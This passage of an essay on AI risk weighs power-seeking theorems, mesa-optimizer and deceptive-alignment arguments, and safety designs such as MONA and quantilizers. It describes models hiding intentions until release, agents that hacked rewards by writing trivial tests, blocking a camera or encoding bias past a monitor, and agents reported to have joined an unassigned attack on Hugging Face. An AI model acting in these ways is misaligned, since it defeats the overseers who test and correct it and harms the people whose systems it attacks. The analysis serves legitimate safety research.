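| | It recognises when it can stop behaving well | A prediction or a learned cue |
| Flawed objective | The objective is wrong somewhere | No search |
| | Something finds the places where it is wrong | Search by the agent or by its training |
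| | The agent chooses what scores highest there | A comparison of options, or a habit that training selected |

No premise strictly needs full search. Some need a substitute for it, though, and a hybrid agent may not have one.

### Pac-Man and the ghost

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the argument about power in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by studying what the best behaviour in an environment usually looks like when the reward could be anything. Suppose that if Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six possible goals if each one assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings in a different order. Death gets the 10 in two of them. An optimal player therefore goes left under two goals and right under four, because there are more endings on the right.

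The general result compares actions across all the variants of any given reward function made by swapping which states get which rewards. Roughly, action A is optimal for at least as many variants as action B if the futures open after A include a matching copy of those open after B. Shutdown usually leads to a single ending with no way out, so agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid it.

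Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most total reward an agent starting from s could collect for a given goal, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front converts the total to the scale of a single step's reward. If each ending's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that leads to one ending has a power of 1/2, a state with a choice of two endings has 2/3, and a state with a choice of three has 3/4.

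Gaining more power does not always help an agent reach its goal. In one small environment in the paper, an agent can move to a state with power 3/4 or to one with power 2/3, but the more powerful state is a detour for two-thirds of the possible goals.

### What the theorem asks of an agent

The theorem assumes that the agent chooses optimally, however it arrives at its choices. A giant table of best moves would satisfy this assumption, and so would one step of lookahead with a perfect evaluator.

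Suppose the fruit is two steps away, and Pac-Man looks one step ahead with no discounting. Without an evaluator, he scores the empty corridor on the right at 0. He goes left into the ghost under the four of six goals that value death at 10 or 5, and has no preference under the other two. He therefore runs into the ghost about as often as an optimal player avoids it. With an evaluator that scores the corridor at the value of the best fruit beyond it, he goes right under four of the six goals, as he would with full search. Turner and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next state. If every state's reward comes from the same distribution, this agent is as likely to go left as right.

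Agents can tend to seek power without being optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with *retargetability*. A way of making decisions is retargetable if, whenever it leads to the smaller set of outcomes, changing its goal can make it lead to the larger set instead. This covers agents that draw several outcomes at random and take the best, agents that choose at random from the top few per cent, and even agents that minimise their reward. An agent that accepts any ending worth at least 3 is sure to survive under the two goals that make death worthless. It has an even chance of surviving under the other four, because death and one fruit are both good enough.

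If the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many versions of the goal lead to the larger set as to the smaller. The tendency can therefore be very strong when an agent that survives can reach many more outcomes than one that doesn't.

When behaviour is learned, retargetability is a property of the training process. A network with no lookahead can learn to fetch cherries or apples depending on what its trainers reward. So the theorem covers even a shallow agent with a narrow evaluator if its developers can train it towards many different outcomes, but it doesn't cover an agent that does the same thing whatever its goal.

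The agent must also be able to reach the outcomes its goal favors. Turner and Tadepalli contrast turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a randomly chosen destination. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning program called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could send it elsewhere. Programs that explore better are easier to retarget with a different reward. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli thought that agents trained by reinforcement learning posed no danger of this kind because they could not learn the complex sequences of actions it would require. That view has been less reassuring since July 2026, when hundreds of agents worked together to break into Hugging Face.

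Limited search also changes which states give an agent power. Turner and colleagues compare two states. The first has three endings, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. The second has two endings, both easy to find. An agent that could search everything would have power 3/4 in the first state and 2/3 in the second. An agent that can find only the easy endings has power 1/2 in the first and 2/3 in the second, so it has more power in the state with fewer endings. A limited agent that seeks power should therefore prefer resources it already knows how to use.

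These results are about the number of goals, not how likely each goal is. Designers do not choose rewards at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good ones. An agent that picks an ending at random also gets fruit two-thirds of the time, but it isn't seeking anything. If someone blocks its path to the fruit, the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to look for another path.

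### Useful, sought, and sought at any price

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him, but he does not try to become one, because trying would take time he values more than the money and he would probably fail. An agent that wants only to deliver milk as soon as possible gains nothing by stopping to acquire resources on the way.

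Gallow models an ideally rational agent with random desires and asks which choices it is more likely to make than chance would predict. He finds three biases, towards options that leave less to luck, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. In an online discussion of the draft, Gallow added that two of the three biases conflict when an agent considers seeking power. More plans begin by gaining power, which favours seeking it, but such plans also leave more to luck. He does not know which effect is stronger.

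Gaining power can have an advantage because more plans begin with it, but this depends on how the agent searches. An agent that compares whole plans might find a thousand that begin by gaining power and ten that do not. A shallow agent compares only the next steps, so gaining power is a single option, and it has an advantage only if the evaluator's score reflects what that power would make possible.

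Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power increases an agent's chance of reaching its goals, that agents are likely to pursue power, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Only the third supports predictions of catastrophe, and it is much harder to establish. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

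In a hybrid agent, this restraint would come from the range of considerations that go into the evaluator's scores. A broader evaluator can make power-seeking more likely, because one that can score for many goals and situations will give high scores to resources that would help. But breadth can also make dangerous power-seeking less likely if it means the evaluator gives proper weight to people.

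An agent whose score includes people can still be dangerous if the weights are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent values each unit of its goal at 1 and the loss of human control at −1,000. It would take control to gain a million units, though not to gain 100. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment *rapid swamping* and argues that nobody has given a good reason to expect it. Rapid swamping does not depend on deep search, but the agent would be dangerous only if it could find the million-unit plan or if its evaluator gave a high score to the plan's first step.

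*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that most goals favour power, but argues that the claim may predict little, because it is often impossible to say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which are the agents people worry about most. A short lookahead makes an agent less likely to be one of them only if its evaluator does not make up for the limited search.

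### A learned taste for resources

Gallow uses random desires to represent ignorance, but an evaluator learns from particular tasks. If resources helped with most of those tasks, the evaluator may score resources highly for that reason alone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office assistant program handles many kinds of task. On 80% of them, administrator access raises its chance of success from 60% to 90%. On the other 20%, the chance is 60% either way. Success gives a reward of 1, asking for access subtracts 0.1, and there is no discounting. The program looks one step ahead and rates each state with a stored score that doesn't depend on the current task. The score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 with access and 0.60 without it. Asking is therefore worth 0.84 − 0.1 = 0.74, which is more than 0.60, so the program asks every time, even on tasks where access doesn't help.

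The assistant asks for access without having worked out what it would do with it. During training, success tended to follow when it had access, and its evaluator recorded the average. If its developers later changed the tasks so that access never helped, it would keep asking until it had learned new scores. An assistant with a broader evaluator that takes the task into account would ask on only 80% of tasks. Deeper search would also prevent the unnecessary requests if it simulated each task to the end.

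The shallow, narrow program seeks influence more often than a better planner with the same purpose because its evaluator has learned to value administrator access in one office. Its scores for control of a company's whole network, or of a power station, depend on how the evaluator generalizes to states it has never encountered. If the scores level off as access grows, the program's tendency to seek access stays weak. If they keep rising, it may take any larger permission that is one easy step away. It would be bad at gaining influence that takes a long, unfamiliar series of steps, because each step would have to score well on its own.

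### A wrong goal without a search

The argument about mesa-optimizers applies only if the trained model searches. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* points out that search takes computation and memory that a network of fixed size could use for a better learned policy, which is a reason to doubt that training will produce search. The earlier argument for search, that a general search procedure is compact, is weaker because training does not strongly favour short programs. The post adds that training may still favour models that steer towards goals in other ways.

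Matthew Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search* describes how an agent that is just a list of rules of the form "if the situation is this, do that" could cause harm. Barnett imagines training such an agent to land a spacecraft on the Moon, with landing pads that are always red during training. A pair of flags is what actually marks a pad, but the agent learns to fire its thrusters according to where the red ground is. After training, it encounters a blue pad and a crater that someone has painted red, and it steers competently into the crater. It does this without comparing plans, and learning more about the Moon would not correct it, because it already locates the red ground correctly.

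The same structure could be far more capable if some of its rules called on powerful tools, such as a theorem prover or a route planner. These tools might search, but the fault is in the rule that determines when to use them.

Evan Hubinger, the lead author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", replied in the comments that this is still optimisation, with an objective that changes from one rule to the next. He expects that people inspecting the model could read such a list of rules fairly easily, and worries more about a model whose objective changes as a result of its own search. Barnett answered that you can describe any system as maximising an objective if the objective can have as many special cases as the system has rules. He also has a practical concern that a tool built to find one clear objective inside a model could miss the danger in this kind of agent.

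Abram Demski later applied the distinction he had drawn in *Selection vs Control* to trained models. A *mesa-searcher* is a trained model that compares options internally, while a *mesa-controller* steers towards an outcome without doing so, like the guided missile described earlier or Barnett's lander. Taken literally, "mesa-controller" could cover almost any competent policy. The worrying ones steer towards something beyond the next moment. A program that answers each question without regard to what happens afterwards may give bad answers, but it isn't steering the world towards any outcome.

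The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related distinction between *clean* and *messy* goal-directedness. In a clean system, the goal is separate from the planner, so someone could in principle replace the goal without changing the planner. In a messy one, the goal is spread over many habits and judgements. A hybrid agent is messy to the extent that its aims are in its evaluator and proposal policy, which also hold much of its skill. Messiness makes a goal harder to read or replace, but it does not make the system harmless. People are messy in this sense, yet they can keep secrets and carry out plans that take decades.

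### Do agents without search fail less systematically?

Hubinger also replied to Barnett, with some uncertainty, that a system would need optimisation to have skills robust enough to pose a serious risk. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen makes the stronger claim that a system can overcome new obstacles only if it chooses its actions based on some model of how they lead to the outcome. On this view, an agent that acts from habit might head for the wrong place in familiar conditions, but in new ones it would fail haphazardly instead of pursuing the wrong goal around every obstacle.

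Barnett's lander gives a way to test this. Suppose it is 10 metres to the left of the red crater and moves 1 metre towards red at each step. In a new environment, wind blows it back 0.3 metres at each step. It still gains 0.7 metres and arrives after 15 steps, without predicting the wind or comparing plans. A planner that assumed still air, calculated ten steps and carried them out without looking again would stop 3 metres short. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* notes that feedback controllers often work well even when people's model of the system is not quite right. (A planner that made a new plan after each step would also arrive.)

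Suppose there is a ridge between the lander and the crater. The rules cover red ground to the left, to the right and directly below, but none of them makes the lander climb, so it hits the ridge every time. A planner with a map of the ground would fly over it.

An agent without search can steadily pursue a wrong goal if moving closer to the goal is enough to overcome the obstacles in its way. It fails when it has to do something that looks like a step backwards, unless training taught it that particular manoeuvre.

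An agent that looks only one step ahead can get past the ridge by climbing if its evaluator scores being high above the ridge as better than being low beside it. The reply therefore applies to agents with a limited set of learned rules, but much less to shallow agents with broad evaluators, which reassess their situation after every step.

The coin-seeking agents described earlier support this reading, since they had no explicit search and still kept failing in the same way. But the obstacles in those levels were kinds they had trained on. In July's attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, the agents looked for new routes when they expected old ones to fail, and they had long written reasoning to help them.

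A better test would train one agent, switch its search on and off in new situations, and check whether its failures tended towards the same outcomes. Hamrick and colleagues switched off MuZero's search, but they measured scores rather than the outcomes the agent steered towards when it lost. Hägele and colleagues' split of error into bias and variance would suit this test if the researchers also measured those outcomes.

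### Behaving well now for the sake of later

The argument about deceptive good behaviour depends most on the model looking far ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has an unwanted aim. Misbehaving in the current training episode is worth 1 to that aim, but its trainers would notice and train the aim away, so it would gain nothing more. Behaving well for ten episodes gains nothing until the model is released, which is worth 20. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per episode, behaving well is worth 0.9¹⁰ × 20 = 6.97, so the model behaves. With γ = 0.7, it is worth only 0.56, so the model misbehaves at once.

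Suppose release is ten episodes away. If a model simulates only five episodes and has no evaluator to score the state it ends in, its search stops before the release, so it misbehaves. But a model can take the release into account without simulating all ten episodes. It can treat "behave until release" as one large step, or it can look one episode ahead and use an evaluator that gives a high score to still being in training with its aim intact.

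The school-leaver's evaluator could learn that score from the lives of earlier students. But the model has never been released during training, so an evaluator that learned only from the model's rewards would have no basis for the score. A language model may have a basis, because it has read about how companies train and release AI systems. This argument is therefore much weaker when the evaluator is narrow, but general knowledge can make up for the missing search depth.

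The model must also care whether a later version of itself keeps its aim. The bias towards keeping one's desires that Gallow describes gives some support for this. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about pursuing its goals without trying to preserve them. If that is right, a model's wish to protect its aim from training would need some other explanation, such as an aim about the distant future. This dispute does not depend on how deeply the agent searches.

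A habit could produce behavior that looks like planned deception. If trainers punish misconduct only when they notice it, a model can learn to behave well whenever there are signs that someone is checking. Similarly, a driver who has learned to brake at the sight of a camera box will brake for an empty box and speed past a hidden camera, whereas a driver who thinks about where the police are likely to be will do neither. A model with this habit could still pass its tests and misbehave after release, but it would not invent new ways to hide, and tests that did not look like tests would probably expose it.

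The July agents worked to get around a check that they only expected, which shows that agents can reason about how people will judge them and act on that reasoning. But they were trying to pass a test that was already under way, and METR reported no evidence that they protected an aim during training so that they could pursue it after release.

### Flawed objectives and who does the searching

Thorstad gives two examples of agents exploiting a badly chosen reward. One agent, rewarded according to how few tomatoes looked dry, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was meant to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's top at the moment of release. It learned to stand the red block on end and let it fall. Thorstad also quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure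 cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test its drugs.

The gardener needs less search than the cancer researcher. It learned to put the bucket on because training rewarded some attempts more than others, so after training it could do this every morning without any lookahead. The cancer researcher has never been rewarded for giving people tumours, so it has to come up with that plan by itself and judge it to be the best.

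Limiting an agent's search therefore does little about flaws that training has already found, but it reduces the number of new flaws the agent can find. As with an evaluator's errors, the number of unusual options the agent compares matters more than how far ahead it looks.

Better estimates help with only part of the problem, because they do not correct a wrong aim. If a system really valued fast cures above everything else, choosing the tumours would not be an estimation error, and more search would help it find them.

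Thorstad doubts that advanced systems will have aims as crude as curing cancer as quickly as possible. He asked GPT-4o what it would do if that were its only aim, and whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. GPT-4o refused and gave the right moral reasons. He thinks that as systems train on a wider range of situations, misunderstandings of their goals will become less common and less extreme.

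His example is good evidence that a language model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but weaker evidence about which plan a model will follow during a long task with a score at the end. Some of the July agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment but joined in anyway. Their attack fell far short of disempowering humanity, so it does not meet Thorstad's demand for evidence of misalignment on that scale.

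### Verdicts for the four kinds of agent

The table covers the four kinds of agent from the courier example. "Holds" means the agent can do what the argument requires. The argument still needs its other premises, such as the agent having a bad aim.

| Argument | Shallow, narrow | Shallow, broad | Deep, narrow | Deep, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power is useful for most goals | Weak. It seeks power where training made that a habit, even when power is useless. | Holds. Its scores for resources follow its current goal. | Partly holds. It seeks power if the benefit falls within its search. | Holds. It is closest to the optimal agent of the theorem. |
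| A model searches for a goal of its own | Fails as stated. It barely searches, but it can follow a wrong cue, as the lander does. | Partly holds. It compares few options, but can pursue a wrong goal in new situations. | Partly holds. It searches, but in new situations bad estimates spoil its plans. | Holds. It can find new routes to a wrong goal. |
| Good behaviour hides other aims | Fails. It can only learn to behave when it seems to be watched. | Possible, if its evaluator knows what happens after training. | Unlikely, unless its search reaches past release. | Holds, if it knows it is in training. |
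| A flawed objective goes to extremes | Partly holds. It repeats flaws that training found, and finds few new ones. | Partly holds. It makes few mistakes about outcomes, but steadily follows a wrong aim. | Holds, mostly as blunders. Its search finds the evaluator's mistakes. | Holds if the aim is wrong. It pursues that aim thoroughly. |

An agent that searches deeply with a narrow evaluator tends to fail by its own standards when it meets something new, which can be destructive but is often easy to notice. One that searches only a few steps ahead with a broad evaluator can look cautious because it never forms a long plan, so inspecting it for long-range plans would not reveal that each of its steps brings it closer to an outcome nobody chose.

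Language models with test-time reasoning search more on some tasks than on others. The same model may answer one question immediately and spend hours on another, trying several approaches and checking each. A risk argument that fails for its quick answers can therefore hold for its long tasks.

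## Safety designs that limit search or broaden the evaluator

Designers can partly control an agent's search and evaluation by training it to optimise over fewer steps, letting it compare fewer options, or changing its evaluator. *SpecBench* (2026) gives one reason to try this. It found that as coding agents improved programs over many rounds, the gap widened between the score they could see and a private score for real quality. Having the agents review their own work helped on one benchmark in a narrow range of conditions, but did not help consistently on the other.

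### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method from Google DeepMind. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the reward that follows it, so an early action that makes later cheating possible gets credit for the cheating. MONA breaks this link. It trains the agent to choose the action with the highest value of

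r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a hand-written rule, but it must not base its estimate on what the action actually led to.

This is the k-step formula with k = 1 and the overseer's approval in place of γ·V(s_1). Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals what an optimal agent would go on to earn, MONA produces an optimal agent. If the approval equals what some expert would go on to earn, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert.

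The limit applies to training, so a model trained this way can still plan when it acts, but training gives it no credit for a plan whose benefits the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, at each step, the agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a human rater expect a good outcome.

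### Easy tests, biased loans and a blocked camera

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, a model asked to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. MONA models earned less reward in training but did better on held-out tests.

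Both methods used the same rewards for each step. The model was already too good at these problems for training to improve it, so the researchers had to prompt it to act as a "bad programmer".

In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that the right answer matched nationality every time and matched the applicant's finances 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

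A model trained the ordinary way exceeded this limit, and a monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, then used the tone of its description to make the decision. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers swapped only the nationalities. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

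The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a four-by-four grid where an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in, so an agent that left the camera unblocked could score only once. An agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push in both. Agents learned to block the camera when they optimised over many steps, but not when they optimised over one.

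Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the figures for agents that used neural networks.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |

Heath took these numbers from the original team's released data, so they confirm its report but are not an independent replication. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the trick, so MONA does more than keep agents from discovering it.

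In a fourth environment, the researchers expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude at auctions. The bidders tried colluding but never settled into it, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

### Who supplies the foresight

Approval substitutes for deeper search. Without it, the grid agents had to optimise over more steps before they could do the task at all. Noisy approval also increased the number of steps they needed, but even with a lot of noise there was a range of step counts at which they did the task without blocking the camera.

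The cheating returns when approval depends on outcomes. In a second version of the loan experiment, a frozen model finished the task from each summary, and the result of its decision became the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the profitable decision. Farquhar and colleagues think approval is safest when the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the job. But they expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, because people can judge plans they could not have made. If the overseer instead runs the whole task and scores the result, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

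This rules out the usual way of building a hybrid agent's evaluator. MuZero's value function, for example, learned from the outcomes of its games. A MONA overseer needs to judge situations just as broadly without learning from the results of the agent's own actions.

Heath tested an imperfect, learned overseer. One small model predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to lead to cheating, and the approval was the first prediction minus the second. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The experiment was also very small. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once.

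MONA also makes systems somewhat less capable. In the 2016 match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, one of AlphaGo's moves looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend MONA for current systems, but expect it to matter for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow.

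It does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answer to each test. Step size matters for the same reason that a cap on lookahead depth does not cap reach. If one step is a week of unsupervised work, the model can do a lot of cheating within it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

### Agents that do what someone would approve of

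An ancestor of MONA is the *approval-directed agent*, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described in 2014. For each possible action, the agent estimates the rating its overseer would give after thinking at length, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent uses these estimated ratings when it chooses an action, whereas MONA uses an overseer's ratings in training.

Arthur takes only actions that look good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker judge of the two limits how well he chooses. Christiano argued that this method would fail gently. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly, and Hugh soon notices. But an agent with a carelessly specified goal may work against its user and have a reason to hide it.

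Arthur's choices are still only as good as Hugh's ratings. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates driving onto a collapsing bridge −1,000 and the detour 0.9, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so Arthur takes the detour.

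Critics objected that an agent searching for the highest rating would find actions that manipulate Hugh into approving. Christiano answered that Arthur should rate single actions, because a search over long sequences has far more chances to find a manipulative one. He also hoped to keep Hugh ahead of Arthur through *iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA), in which overseer and agent grow more capable together. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* treats act-based approval and IDA as separate foundations of his work, so someone who doubts IDA can still take act-based approval seriously.

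### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, a proposed alternative to a maximiser, limits how hard an agent selects among actions without changing its lookahead. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, gives her example of a maximiser that is told to win money on the stock market and pursues that goal regardless of whether it causes a crash.

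A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks them by estimated score and picks at random from the top share q, with common actions more likely than rare ones. If q is 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was among human traders. For any harm whose cost is never negative, it follows that

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of an ordinary action

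This holds however badly the evaluator has misjudged the harmful actions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that profits on human trades are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that one trade in ten million causes a crash costing 10 million. A human trade then has an expected crash cost of 1. The evaluator estimates profit correctly but leaves out crash costs, and in the worst case it ranks the trades that cause crashes highest.

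| How the agent chooses | Average profit | Worst-case expected cost | Profit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a random human trade | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| Top 50% | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| Top 14% | 93 | 7 | 86 |
| Top 1% | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| Always takes the highest score | 100 | 10 million | About −10 million |

A moderate amount of selection captures most of the profit, and the last few points cost a great deal. The best share here is about 14%, but calculating it requires knowing how often crashes happen and what they cost. Farquhar and colleagues similarly complain that the share and the starting distribution are hard to choose.

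Best-of-N sampling has the same guarantee with N in place of 1/q, because taking the best of 16 answers makes no answer more than 16 times as likely. In the earlier example where the top 2% of answers were worthless, the chance of choosing one of them is at most 16 × 2% = 32%, and the actual chance is 28%. With 64 answers, the limit exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee, and the actual chance is 73%.

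The guarantee depends on whether the agent samples single actions or whole plans. If it picks ten actions in turn, each from the top 10%, a disaster that needs a particular choice at every step can become up to 10 billion times as likely. Sampling whole plans avoids this, but it requires a distribution of ordinary whole plans.

The cost must also be one-sided. If disasters and windfalls were equally common and equally large among ordinary trades, the average cost would be zero, and the formula would give a limit of zero even if the top trades included all the disasters and no windfalls. Taylor's method therefore suits limited tasks better than ones with enormous possible benefits. It does not by itself stop an agent from seeking power, since Turner and Tadepalli's result covers agents that pick from the top few per cent. Any protection against power-seeking has to come from a starting distribution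 in which people seldom seize power.

### Redirecting a search that is already there

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed leaving the search at full strength and changing its goal. *The pointer resolution problem* describes how researchers would find the model's internal concept of what they want, such as the user's intention, find its internal search process, and then rewire the search to aim at that concept. They would not have to write down human values, because the model has learned a concept of them and its general-purpose search already accepts many goals.

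To redirect a network's search toward a chosen target, researchers would need tools that reliably identify both the search and the target concept inside the network. Even if the model has a concept that corresponds to what people care about, that concept may be fuzzy. Redirecting a search toward a poorly identified target could be worse than leaving it alone, whereas a method such as debate, in which models point out flaws in each other's arguments, can still get some use from weak tools.

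Other critics doubt that most of the selection happens in the search. A model can't compare 10^100 plans, so it may compare only ten, or a million, and most plans are ruled out when it decides which to consider. Changing the goal used to compare plans doesn't change which plans the model proposes. One critic imagined asking Stockfish to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning. The search could use the new goal, but the evaluator and the tables of solved endgames would still be designed for winning.

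In the courier example, cancelling the parcel effectively changed the target, and only the shallow agent with stored scores failed to adjust. Redirecting an agent should therefore work best when its search reaches the outcomes that matter or its evaluator can score for the new goal.

Wentworth accepts that most of the work may lie in specifying the problem, and perhaps in the subgoals and heuristics. If he is right that a general search can keep or rebuild many of its heuristics when the goal changes, a redirected model would lose less than Stockfish would. His proposal assumes that trained models contain this kind of search, which its critics dispute.

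### Using an evaluator without aiming at its score

Alex Turner, who led the work on the theorem about power, argued against building agents that search for whatever plan an evaluator scores highest. Suppose the evaluator is a model of a clever person guessing how many diamonds a plan will produce. An agent that wants the highest score gains as much from a plan that makes the model guess too high as from one that produces diamonds.

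Turner wants agents that care about the outcome and consult their own judgement along the way, like a builder who wants a sturdy house. This builder may show an inspector the drawings, and may even think of deceiving the inspector, but has no reason to do it because it would not make the house any sturdier. A builder who wants the inspector's signature may also show drawings, but gains by including a wall that will never exist.

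This argument clearly applies to approval-directed agents, since they choose actions for their ratings. It applies less clearly to MONA, which rewards actions that get approval during training. As supporters of the case for judgement pointed out, an agent need not come to aim at the reward it gets in training. If a MONA agent does, the incentive to influence approval, which Farquhar and colleagues describe, is the one Turner warns about.

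One reply was that capable planning requires searching against a learned evaluator. An agent can copy what others have done or practise until it gets good, but where it has no examples to copy and can't practise much, it has to plan with a world model and choose the plan that the evaluator scores highest. The reply cited Go programs as evidence that such agents need not be hard to align, but agreed that overoptimising the score is the main threat. Go is a mixed example, because the attack on KataGo exploited an error that the program's search could not correct.

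Part of the disagreement is about how widely the agent searches. Turner's objection is strongest against an agent that searches all possible plans, and weaker against one that compares a few plans suggested by sensible habits. The reply assumes only an agent between these two.

### What each design needs from its evaluator

MONA needs an overseer that can judge, one step at a time, which actions will help later. The overseer need not understand the agent's whole plan or recognise cheating, but it must not be fooled by actions chosen to win its approval within a single step. This is difficult when the steps are long, and Heath's experiment shows how much ability an agent can lose when the overseer judges actions poorly.

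Quantilization can tolerate an evaluator that is badly wrong about rare actions, but it needs useful scores for common actions and a starting distribution that is already safe. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that weaker optimisation does not repair an unreliable score. If people take a harmful action one time in five and the evaluator scores it highest, a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% will take it every time.

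Redirecting the search places the greatest demands on the evaluator, since the whole search then optimizes for one internal concept. If the model's concept of the user's intention is slightly wrong in unfamiliar situations, a strong search will favor plans that lead to those situations. Taking the lowest of several scores as a precaution, as Chang and colleagues did, helps only where the scores are wrong in different ways.

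Turner's preferred agent can tolerate an evaluator with exploitable mistakes because the agent is not trying to exploit them. But its developers must first train it to care about the right outcome, and the evaluators they use to judge its behaviour during that training also make mistakes.
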